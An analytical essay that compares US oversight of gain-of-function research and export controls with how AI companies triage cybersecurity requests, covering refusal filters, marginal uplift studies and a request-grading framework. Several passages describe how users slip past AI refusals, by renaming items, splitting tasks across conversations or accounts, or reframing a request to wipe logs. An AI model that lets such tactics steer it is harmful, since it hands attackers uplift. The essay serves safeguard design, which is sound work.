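Sixty of these projects use a listed agent and 50 are likely to have a listed effect, but only six meet both conditions. Leaving out the 54 that use a listed agent but are unlikely to have a listed effect seems sensible, since a laboratory can work on a dangerous microbe without making it more dangerous, for example to improve a diagnostic test. The 44 that are likely to have a listed effect but use an unlisted agent are a bigger worry, because they include any project that would make an unlisted virus spread more easily.

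The 2012 list did not include the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. But in October 2014, the White House paused funding for certain experiments on those viruses and on influenza, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The 2017 conditions for funding

The policy that ended the pause described the dangerous organisms by their traits. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, quotes the definition that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted in 2017. A "potential pandemic pathogen" is likely to spread widely and to cause serious illness or death. An "enhanced" one results from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. Pathogens found in nature didn't count as enhanced, however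 dangerous they were.

HHS would fund work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen only if it met eight conditions. Independent experts had to find the science sound. The pathogen had to be a credible source of a future human pandemic, because research on a threat that could plausibly arise in nature has more to offer public health than research on one that could not. The expected benefits to society had to justify the risks, and there had to be no safer way to answer the same question equally well. The researchers and their institution had to show that they could work safely and respond to accidents and security breaches. The remaining conditions concerned responsible communication of the results, continued oversight and ethics.

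An inspector can check much of an institution's capacity by visiting the laboratory and reading its training and accident records. It is harder to settle whether a safer method exists, because the two sides disagree about what the research needs to show. Critics suggest working with weakened strains or computer models. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters reply that only an experiment on the real virus can prove that it could become able to cause a pandemic.

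Benefit is the most disputed condition. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), which reviewed the literature and interviewed eight experts, found broad agreement that such work poses safety and security risks, but not on how far it had led directly to vaccines and treatments. Some researchers doubt that anyone can reliably compare the risks with the benefits, partly because no single database collects laboratory accidents. Others answer that engineers and regulators in other fields routinely assess risks with incomplete data.

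Incomplete data can reverse the result of weighing a project's benefits against its risks. Suppose a project's findings would save ten lives and an escaped pathogen would kill a million people. If the chance of an escape is one in 10,000, the expected loss is 100 lives, and the project should not go ahead. If the chance is one in 10 million, the expected loss falls to a tenth of a life, and the project looks worthwhile. Two careful reviewers could easily differ by that much when estimating the chance of an event that has rarely or never happened.

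### Three reviews in five years

HHS reviewed three proposals under the framework between late 2017 and January 2023, all referred by NIH (The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*). No other department adopted its own review process.

The low number may mean only that scientists rarely propose such work, or it may mean that agencies failed to refer projects they should have. GAO found that HHS had never set a standard for when an agency should "reasonably" anticipate an enhanced pathogen, so the department couldn't be sure it was seeing every relevant proposal. HHS also didn't publish how many researchers withdrew a proposal after a referral, which makes it hard to know whether the prospect of review discouraged them.

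A disputed coronavirus project shows how much the policies' wording mattered. NIH funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where researchers modified a bat virus and found that the modified virus could infect human cells. Some critics argued that the 2014 pause and later the 2017 framework should have applied. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the modification had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly decided that neither policy covered the project.

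The advisory board also thought the framework too narrow. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times* that a draft of its proposals would extend review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate. Figures cited by the Congressional Research Service help illustrate the board's reasoning. The fatality rate was about 60% for human cases of H5N1 at the time of the early outbreaks and 1.1% for COVID-19 in the United States. A virus that kills 1.1% of 100 million patients causes 1.1 million deaths, far more than the 6,000 caused by one that kills 60% of 10,000 patients.

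In 2023, GAO asked HHS to define its standard and tell the public more about who carried out the reviews and how. HHS had done neither by December 2025.

### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

In May 2024, the White House combined the two lines of policy. Category 1 was dual-use research of concern. It was still based on a list, but a much longer one that included everything on the federal register of "select agents", which laboratories need permission to hold. Institutions and funding agencies would oversee this research. Category 2 covered experiments that could turn any pathogen into a significant pandemic threat. The disease needed only to be moderate to severe, which addressed the board's complaint about fatality rates. Category 2 research could also need review by the funding agency's parent department.

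Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter rules, gave the policy an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" than what it replaced. People who would have to apply it were more critical. At a two-day workshop held by Gillum and colleagues, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers complained of undefined terms and predicted that two institutions would interpret the same rule differently. The organizers invited participants through professional networks, so the group may not be typical, but it included people whose job was to explain the policy to scientists.

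The policy never took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" as work on an infectious agent or toxin that involves "enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". The definition also listed outcomes that could have significant consequences for society. Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that these outcomes resembled the effects in the earlier policies.

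NIH had to apply the order before anyone had written detailed rules. Within two days it stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, and in June 2025 it told everyone it funded to check their projects for such research by the end of the month (NIH (2025)). NIH staff and leaders then disagreed over how much judgment to use. In a statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH says that staff at its infectious disease institute identified projects that could meet the definition, then "inappropriately" removed those they considered safe. NIH's principal deputy director ordered them to submit the full list.

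NIH suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organization, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis and reported that a letter to the White House flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis already infects people all over the world, and the suspended projects included basic research on how the bacterium works. Scientific societies protested in *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* that the suspensions hampered work on treatments and diagnostic tests. By September, the replacement policy had missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who supported tighter control and had briefly advised NIH on the policy, told Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing".

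### What the 2026 policy says

The replacement U.S. Government policy is dated 20 July 2026. It covers research as dangerous gain-of-function research only if the work "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects of 2012. The policy drops the list of agents and applies to any biological agent, which it defines to include microbes that harm plants, spoil food or damage materials.

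In the grid above, dropping the agent condition would raise the number of projects for review from six to 50. The second condition, which concerns significant consequences, should reduce that number. Consequences are significant if they would substantially harm public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy's example is a surge in patients that impairs the health system. Consequences can also come from an "information hazard", so a project may qualify because of what its results would teach someone.

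| Policy | Organisms | Effects | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 listed agents and toxins | Seven listed effects | Review, and a plan to reduce the risks |
| 2017 | Pathogens with pandemic potential | Greater spread or harm | Departmental review before funding |
| 2024, Category 1 | A longer list | Listed kinds of experiment | Review by institution and funding agency |
| 2024, Category 2 | Any pathogen | Creation of a significant pandemic threat | Further review, by the department where there was one |
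| 2026 | Any biological agent | Seven outcomes, with significant consequences | Funding ban, or outside review if the danger is only potential |

The government can't fund research that meets the definition. It can fund "potential" dangerous research, which "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes, after an outside body has confirmed that the project is not of the banned kind. The two groups therefore differ in how likely the outcome is. For the potential group, experts should expect the outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. GAO had asked for this sort of standard, although the policy attaches no number to it. The policy doesn't define "substantial risk". A researcher who thinks a project has a 10% chance of making a virus more transmissible can tell that it needs review, but not whether the government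 may fund it.

Benefits play a smaller role in the policy than they did in 2017. Under a footnote, reviewers should weigh a contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, against the possible harm. Researchers and their institutions must also assess risks and benefits before the outside body sees a project. Yet the policy defines the accompanying safety plan as one that ensures no dangerous research takes place, and not as a plan for carrying out even "potential" dangerous research. Read literally, this definition leaves the outside body little to approve. It probably means that researchers must change the experiment until the danger is remote.

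The applicant's written statement about the project is the first of several checks. An official at the institution certifies that the application is truthful, a committee of at least five experts examines any potentially dangerous project, and the funding agency reviews every statement for the proposals it is considering. The policy also makes compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term from the False Claims Act. Under that act, someone who knowingly gets federal money through a material falsehood can owe three times the government's loss.

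The single outside body will include specialists in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. The policy calls it an independent third party, but the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. It can finish an expedited review within 30 days when a project responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security.

A separate ban covers life-science research, dangerous or not, conducted in a "country of concern" or by listed people and institutions abroad. For research in other countries, the funding agency has to assess whether local oversight is adequate. The policy does not prohibit designing a new organism in software unless a listed foreign party is involved, but it applies once a proposal includes plans to make the organism.

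### How scientists and officials received it

The U.S. Government presents the policy as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several "complex and subjective policies". HHS welcomed it. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes Vangie Dennis, a consultant on surgical care, who thought the policy reduced risk while maintaining support for research.

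Many specialists doubted that the standard was clear. Lipsitch said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that agencies could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thought the government meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology's strategy chief told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

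Lipsitch's objection is the hardest for the government to answer because he wanted stricter rules. The government made the test less subjective by removing the overlap between several policies, but it also removed the list, which was the least subjective part of the old test. The critics' predictions of lost research are harder to assess until agencies apply the policy. The tuberculosis suspensions show that research can be halted when officials apply a broad definition and forbid their staff to narrow it.

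### Lists and outcome tests

A researcher can check a list in a minute to see whether a rule might apply, and two institutions will nearly always agree on the answer. But a list can't cover an organism that nobody has thought to add. Lists also work best for things that few people need to handle, because adding a widely handled organism can do harm. HHS officials told GAO that adding the virus that causes COVID-19 to the select agent list would subject hospitals and testing laboratories to extra reporting and inspections in the middle of a pandemic. The law lets HHS waive those requirements for at most 60 days.

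An outcome test can cover a new virus on the day someone discovers it. But it requires an expert to predict the result of an experiment nobody has done, and researchers often do experiments because they can't predict the result. The expert may also work for the institution that wants the grant. The Congressional Research Service warns that a broad definition can disrupt harmless work, that a narrow one may have little effect, and that researchers can interpret either one to exclude their own projects.

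Reviewing only projects that meet both tests, as in 2012, takes little work but misses a lot of dangerous research. Reviewing projects that meet either test would send 104 of the 1,000 projects in the grid to review, most of them harmless. Category 2 of the 2024 policy was a reasonable compromise because it applied an outcome test, with no list, to the few experiments that could start a pandemic, while ordinary oversight used a list. Unfortunately, nobody got to see how it worked.

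### Why the reviewers could take months

A panel that reviews three proposals in five years has plenty of time for each. The wider group of laboratories that hold select agents is also small, with 226 organizations and 8,599 people registered by 2023. Reviewers know where these people work and can ask for more information, inspect the building, or require a change to the experiment.

Researchers also wait for a funding agency's decision because they need the money. Most of the work can't start until the agency decides, and the agency can stop later payments if the researchers break their promises. It has no such power over a company that uses its own funds or a laboratory abroad that has never applied for an American grant.

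The 2026 policy will strain this arrangement further. If all the awards that NIH suspended or flagged in 2025 went to the new body, it would have more than 210 cases, about 70 times as many as HHS reviewed under the 2017 framework up to January 2023. An AI system with millions of users can send such a panel only a handful of its difficult requests, the most serious ones.

### Lists in a refusal policy

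An AI system can easily recognize a listed subject. If a user names a pathogen or a model of power station controller, even a simple filter can find the name, and anyone can check the match by reading the request. But the user can evade the filter almost as easily by describing the item without naming it or by asking about a close relative. A filter that looks only for names also blocks requests from students, journalists and nurses, who have far more reason than attackers to mention a disease.

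Requiring a listed effect as well would spare most of them. Suppose a company lists medical devices as a subject and interference with a working device as an effect. A hospital engineer who asks what an old pump's error codes mean meets only the first condition, while someone who wants to change a pump's dose without the nurses noticing meets both. But computer security has an equivalent of the 44 missed projects. A flaw in an obscure piece of shared software can affect thousands of products, and that software may not be on anyone's list.

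### Severity in a refusal policy

An AI system can often identify what kind of harm an answer might do, but the scale is harder to judge. An exploit for a camera is more serious if a million people own that camera, or if the exploit can spread from one camera to the next by itself. The system can read the code to check whether it spreads and may be able to look up sales figures, but nobody can verify a prediction of damage before it happens.

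Judging a request by its severity has an advantage over judging the user's good faith, because the user's story changes severity very little. Someone may claim to be testing one camera at home, but a finished exploit will still work on all the others like it. Users can disguise severity, but this takes more effort and usually means asking for harmless-looking parts in separate conversations.

The more unlikely the disasters a rule takes into account, the more legitimate users it will refuse. Almost any security advice could contribute to a catastrophe if enough other things went wrong. The biology policy excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely, and AI refusal rules could usefully copy this, preferably with worked examples to show where the line falls. A company could then accept more refusals of legitimate users for the few requests where a mistake might kill people, and far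 fewer where the worst likely result is a broken website.

### Benefit in a refusal policy

An AI system mostly can't check the benefit of a single answer, because it depends on what the user does next. A user can also easily invent an important purpose. Weighing benefits request by request would therefore favor people who describe their purpose persuasively over, for example, a technician who is repairing a pump that patients depend on and might not think to mention them.

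A company can weigh benefits better when it writes its rules than its AI system can when it answers a request. The company could ask experts to spend months on one category, such as proofs that a medical device has a flaw, and estimate who asks for them, how often they help and how much damage they could do. The system would then apply the experts' conclusion in seconds. The estimates would still be rough, as they are in biology, but the company could revise them when it learned of misuse or of honest users it had turned away.

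The 2017 condition about safer alternatives is more useful in an individual conversation, because an AI system can supply the alternative itself. A grant reviewer who thinks a weakened strain would be enough has to send the proposal back. An AI system asked for a full attack on the pump can immediately write a test that proves the flaw on a disconnected device without changing any doses. The engineer can still use that test to convince the manufacturer.

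## Whether publication or prior availability settles the matter

The export controls on intrusion software don't apply to published information, however useful it might be to an attacker. American officials have followed a broader version of this rule for decades, and mostly have not restricted scientific knowledge that is already public or that its authors intend to publish. Users make a similar argument when an AI system declines to explain something they could find in a textbook.

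### The 1985 directive on research

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet bloc was getting militarily useful technology from American universities. According to Physics Today, they used export regulations and a 1981 change to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. Scientific societies protested. A National Academy of Sciences study, sponsored partly by the Defense Department, concluded that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through open scientific communication.

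That conclusion is part of the reasoning in the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to industrial development and proprietary research. If national security requires control over such federally funded research at a university or laboratory, the government has to classify it. Agencies can't otherwise restrict the work unless a statute allows it, so the directive leaves very little between classified and open research.

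### The exemptions in export law

American export regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), treat information or software as published once the public can get it and is free to pass it on. A library copy, a talk at an open conference or a public web page is enough. A manuscript also counts when its author sends it to journal editors or reviewers and intends to make it public if they accept it. A separate exemption covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish and are free to publish. The Wassenaar lists contain similar exemptions for public information and basic scientific research.

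The exemption for published information is a poor measure of danger because it can restrict a private disclosure more than a public one. An American may need a licence to send a confidential explanation of exploit development to one private researcher in China, but can post the same explanation on a public website without one. The exemption makes more sense as a limit on censorship, and as an admission that officials can't take back what people have already read.

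The exemption for research also discourages checks before publication. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* explains that research loses the exemption if the funding agency insists on reviewing the results for national security reasons. Foreign students in the laboratory might then need licences to see their own group's work. The research regains the exemption once the agency's conditions are met and the researchers are free to publish.

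Two kinds of material can stay under legal control even after publication: certain encryption software, and files that someone can load straight into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a gun. A machine can use either more or less as it stands, which isn't true of a printed explanation.

### The encryption cases

American officials drew this distinction between reading material and working tools in the 1990s, when they treated encryption software as a munition. In 1994, the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier, needed an export licence. Officials said the book, which included printed source code, didn't need one. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and they said it did need a licence. The U.S. Department of State (1995) told Karn that it controlled the diskette because the software "can function to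 encrypt communications", not because of any information in it.

Karn sued and lost in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The judge found it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently, since Karn conceded that using the printed code, which someone would have to type in or scan, took "greater effort and time". Karn also argued that foreigners could already get such code from the book or the internet, so controlling the diskette protected nobody. The judge refused to consider this argument because courts should not second-guess foreign policy, and the President had decided that the spread of encryption products would harm the country.

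Another court took prior availability somewhat more seriously. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. Officials allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but said that an electronic copy might need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Judges could still consider what the code does, but the government would have to show that its rule relieved a real harm "in a direct and material way", which is difficult if foreigners can download the same code elsewhere. The court sent the case back without applying the test because the government had just relaxed its rules.

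The mathematician Daniel Bernstein came closest to a final victory. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that a trial judge found the encryption rules unconstitutional in 1997 because they required permission before publication, and that the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision in May 1999. That September, in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. According to Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, the trial judge dismissed the case after a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of the newer rules. The courts never decided whether the newer rules were constitutional.

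### The bird flu papers

Karn and Junger wanted to export a kind of code already available abroad. In 2011, American officials faced a harder case involving results not yet published.

Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had separately modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for people. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. The US government had helped fund both projects, but the Congressional Research Service notes that NIH didn't realize the results were dual use until the papers reached the journals.

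The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the H5N1 papers. In 2005, the board had supported open publication of work on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. This time it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) calls this recommendation unprecedented.

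The government could only recommend the cuts, because it had no power over the journals. The editors agreed to consider them if officials could find a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them, but no system for doing so existed. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* describes the frustration of the security scholar John Steinbruner, whose group had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need to build one.

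Officials never found a workable system. They would have had to decide who qualified, who would store the details, and how to stop a qualified scientist from passing them on. A World Health Organization panel that met in February 2012 also pointed out that countries supply flu virus samples partly in exchange for a share in the benefits of research, and that some might stop if Americans controlled access to the results.

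The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised papers, new data on the virus and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12–6 vote to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought that nobody could misuse the results in the near term, that the results might help scientists watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority thought someone could soon misuse Fouchier's results and that surveillance was too slow to benefit much from them. Both journals published the papers later that year.

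The reversal only weakly supports a rule against restricting research meant for publication. Both authors had always meant to publish, and the board gave this no weight. It looked at what the papers contained, and the majority still wanted Fouchier's paper to omit any further information that would help someone make a virus both deadly and easily spread. There was also no way to share the details selectively, which counted against withholding them. In November 2012, the NSABB still described decisions about distribution as "binary", meaning that the government could either allow open publication or severely restrict access, for example by classifying the results.

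An AI company is better placed than the board was, because it can give a full answer to users it has checked and a partial answer to everyone else. It can also reverse a refusal later, while a journal can't take back a paper it has published.

### A licence to publish

The NIH director endorsed publication of both papers in April 2012. But the Dutch government was still using export law to stop Fouchier from sending the revised paper to *Science*, CIDRAP News reported in *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. According to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, the American debate had surprised Dutch officials, and they saw an export licence as their only available instrument.

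Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) puts the possible penalty for publishing without one at six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April.

Erasmus then sued to establish that scientists don't need an export licence to publish. In September 2013, a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. DutchNews.nl's *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013) reports that the judges considered a permit necessary under European rules against the spread of biological weapons. In mid-2015, an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling because Fouchier had already applied for and received the licence, so the lower court had nothing to decide.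 This left open whether scientists need a licence to publish.

The exemption for published information did little to help Fouchier because the dispute was over publication itself. American regulations avoid this problem by treating a manuscript as published when its author submits it to a journal. Dutch officials instead treated submission as an export.

### "It is already public"

Suppose a user asks an AI system how to get into the security camera with the factory password, and points out that the method is on the internet. The full argument for answering has four steps:

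1. The information is already public.
2. The user could find it and use it without the system's help.
3. The answer would contain nothing beyond what is public.
4. An answer that adds nothing to what a person can do can't make that person more dangerous.

The fourth step is close to true by definition, and the first is often true. The whole argument succeeds for a simple fact, such as a password printed in the camera's manual, but is less convincing when the system does some work on the public information.

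One kind of work is gathering facts that are public but scattered. A manual may give the password format, a forum post may explain how to switch on remote login, and a conference talk may describe a flaw in the login program. A beginner who finds one might not know that the other two exist or that the three fit together. The bird flu board noted that both research groups had used well-known techniques, but the combination still produced a result that worried the board.

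Adapting public material to a particular target goes further, because the result may never have been published. An exploit written for one version of the firmware often fails on the next. If the system rewrites it for the user's version, the third step of the argument is false, even though the original exploit is easy to find online.

Saving time can matter even when the user would eventually have succeeded alone. If it takes two days to find and understand the method for attacking one camera model, someone who wants to attack 50 models needs 100 days. At two minutes each, the same work takes less than two hours. Speed also matters after a manufacturer releases a fix, because an attacker has to finish before owners install it.

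Published exploits may also contain mistakes, and a beginner who meets an unfamiliar error message may give up. An AI system can explain the message and suggest a correction, as any experienced programmer could if the beginner had one to ask.

Honest users also benefit from this kind of help. The hospital engineer may need to combine several old documents about the pump or adapt a public test to its firmware. If answers based on public information added nothing, the engineer would lose nothing if they were refused. People ask because the answers are useful, so a company can't assume that the same answers help everyone except attackers.

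### Marginal contribution

The underlying issue is an answer's marginal contribution, meaning how much it adds to what the requester could already do or find. The NSABB came close to this idea when it listed features of flu research that might justify limiting publication. One was that someone could misuse the results with "little or no additional information" and readily available skills and materials. But that measures only how much work remains after reading. If every library already has a complete set of instructions, printing it again adds almost nothing, even though the instructions leave the reader little work to do.

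A company could estimate marginal contribution by recruiting 200 beginners and giving them a day to break into a test camera. Half would have only a search engine, and the rest would also have the AI system. The table gives invented results for three versions of the task, all based on public information.

| What is public | Successes per 100 with search alone | Successes per 100 with the AI system as well | Marginal contribution |
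|---|---|---|---|
| A password printed in the manual | 95 | 97 | 2 |
| A method spread over several web pages | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| An exploit for a different firmware version | 5 | 60 | 55 |

A rule based on prior publication would treat the three tasks alike, but the experiment suggests that the system should be most cautious about adapting the exploit.

The result depends heavily on who takes part. Experts might succeed nearly every time without the system, in which case it only saves them time. The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. If that group can use a rival company's AI system, the measured contribution will shrink. Every company could then conclude that its own answers add little, even if the companies together have made the attack much easier.

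Experiments take too long to run for each request, so a company would have to apply their results to whole categories of requests. Some refusal frameworks rate a request's technical complexity, and that rating can serve as a rough substitute for an experiment.

### Two experiments with novices

One such experiment in biology, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, using questions and coding exercises done on a computer. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure, a 4.16-fold improvement, compares odds. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4.

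The size of the benefit varied widely. On one coding exercise, the average score was 0.78 with the models and 0.17 without them. On a test with long written answers, novices with the models scored 0.53 and those without them scored 0.58, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory, where they needed practical skill as well as information. Access to AI didn't significantly increase the number who completed a core set of tasks. But it reduced the time and attempts needed to succeed at one task, and novices with AI tended to get further through the procedures.

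The laboratory participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and some hardly used them, so more skilled users might have gained more. The study also used models from mid-2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones. Scores on computer exercises, however, may overstate what untrained people can accomplish in practice.

Cybersecurity probably resembles the computer exercises more than the laboratory work. Someone attacking a test camera can run a command, read the error and try again within seconds, without any manual skill, so the laboratory result is not very reassuring about security requests. But a real attacker may also have to choose a target and avoid detection for weeks, which a one-day test of breaking into a camera would not measure. Tests of novices will also become less informative as AI agents do more of the work, because the user's skill will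 matter less.

### Applying the two criteria

An AI system with a search tool can often confirm that a fact or an exploit is public by finding a link to it, which anyone can then check. Confirming that something isn't public is much harder, since a search can miss an obscure forum or a paper in another language. The system also can't assume that everything it learned in training is still easy to find.

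A user could fake publication by posting a stolen document online and then citing the page, but this takes some effort. It is easier to ask for a "summary" of ten public documents when the summary would be a new set of instructions. The system should therefore compare its whole answer with the public sources, and not just check that each fact appears in one of them.

Treating prior publication as a reason to answer does little harm to legitimate users, but requiring it would harm them considerably. Far more is written about popular cameras than about old hospital pumps, so the requirement would exclude more legitimate questions about the pumps. A system that helped only with published flaws would also refuse an engineer who has just discovered a new one and needs to have it fixed.

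Marginal contribution is closer to what matters, but the system can estimate only how far its answer goes beyond public sources, not how much the user already knows. The wording of a request gives some clues to the user's skill, but nobody can verify them during a conversation. A company can check its estimate for a category of requests with an experiment, although it would have to repeat the experiment as models and public tools improve.

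A user can make an answer's contribution look small by claiming to have done all but the last step, or by splitting the task into parts that each add little. The system can partly counter splitting by considering the whole conversation, but not if the user spreads the parts over several accounts.

The people who gain most from an answer are often beginners, and most beginners are students, hobbyists or staff who have inherited a system they don't understand. A rule that refused every answer with a large marginal contribution would refuse them when help was most useful. A company should therefore also consider how severe the harm could be. Its system could teach a beginner a great deal about why cameras with factory passwords are insecure, but refuse to make even a modest improvement to an exploit that spreads between hospital pumps.

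## How AI companies decide cybersecurity requests now

AI companies decide how to handle cybersecurity requests mainly by what the user asks for and who the user is. Judging the content takes seconds and works even for anonymous users. Checking identity can take days or weeks, but it lets a company help some users with requests it would otherwise refuse.

### Grading what a request asks for

Linder and colleagues proposed their content-based framework in February 2026. Cybersecurity experts wrote sample requests, ranging from harmless to clearly malicious, and graded the technical substance of each on a set of dimensions, ignoring any stated purpose. Whenever two requests had the same grades but seemed to deserve different answers, the group revised the dimensions, and it ended up with five.

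| Dimension | What it estimates | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Almost none, minimal, meaningful, full or nearly full |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Negligible, low, medium, high, critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer contains | Non-expert, apprentice (1–3 years), practitioner (3–10 years), expert (over 10 years) |
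| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve security | Negligible, moderate, significant, essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Extremely rare, quite uncommon, occasional, quite common, extremely common |

Contribution and risk are estimates of possible harm, while benefit and frequency are estimates of value to defenders. Complexity affects both. An answer that normally takes an expert to write adds a lot to what a novice attacker can do, but it may be just as valuable to a small hospital that can't afford an expert.

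How common a request is mostly indicates how many people a refusal would inconvenience. Rarity is also only weak evidence of malice, because administrators seldom do some legitimate jobs, such as installing a new security certificate.

The grades can separate requests that look alike. Two of the sample requests are for ways to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco network device. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists both under the same heading. The experts graded the Windows request as low risk, apprentice-level and quite common, since many ordinary programs start at login, and the Cisco request as medium risk, expert-level and quite uncommon.

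### Ignoring the stated purpose

The experts also graded the request to copy passwords from a company's cloud storage and wipe the logs, which three leading models refused or carried out depending on how it was introduced. They judged that the request would contribute meaningfully to a medium-risk attack, and that it was technically simple, of limited use to defenders and rare in normal practice. The introduction changes none of these grades, so a system that followed the framework would treat both versions the same way.

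Linder and colleagues note that an explicitly malicious introduction changes only the stated intent. If the models refused the version with that introduction, the refusal was sensible, and the mistake was to carry out the version without it, since defenders rarely need to delete a day's logs. Hardly anyone has a reason to fake bad intentions, so a company could ignore reassuring statements and still act on incriminating ones.

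### From grades to decisions

A company still has to decide which combinations of grades qualify a request for an answer. Linder and colleagues give three sample decision trees and recommend none of them. The most restrictive one uses two of the five dimensions and allows a request if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The other two use all five. The table shows their decisions on four combinations, all with a meaningful contribution and medium risk.

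| Complexity | Defensive benefit | Frequency | Permissive policy | Middle policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice | Significant | Quite common | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| Apprentice | Significant | Quite uncommon | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Expert | Significant | Quite common | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| Expert | Moderate | Quite common | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |

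Under the middle policy, either a lower frequency or a lower benefit is enough to turn an answer into a refusal. The restrictive policy would block much useful work. For example, it would block a request to review a network's address settings and suggest more secure ones, because the experts graded that request as medium risk.

The grades depend on human judgment, because Linder and colleagues labelled their samples by hand and did not build a system to label new requests automatically. Their experts sometimes disagreed, for example on whether extracting data from a certain Windows password database takes an apprentice or a practitioner. Averaging several experts' grades would help in such cases. Frequency is harder to judge because each expert knows only a few workplaces, so Linder and colleagues suggest using data on real requests instead.

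The framework also grades requests one at a time. The paper uses GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that misused an AI system, as an example of how requests that each contribute little can add up to most of an attack. Linder and colleagues conclude that a company also needs to monitor sequences of requests. They would consider adding a dimension for whether the system explains an action or performs it, since the five existing dimensions don't distinguish between the two.

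### Anthropic's content categories

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already uses a simpler content test. Anthropic trained the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it offers to the general public, to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing malware, evading antivirus software and sabotaging physical equipment
- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, writing exploits and finding flaws that other widely available models would miss
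- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can find
- benign uses, such as debugging, installing patches and reverse engineering malware

The filters are supposed to block prohibited and high-risk uses and allow benign ones. Anthropic doesn't consider low-risk uses very worrying, but its filters still block a large share of them as a "safety margin". Filters can't classify every request correctly, so Anthropic sets them to allow only requests that look clearly safe. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

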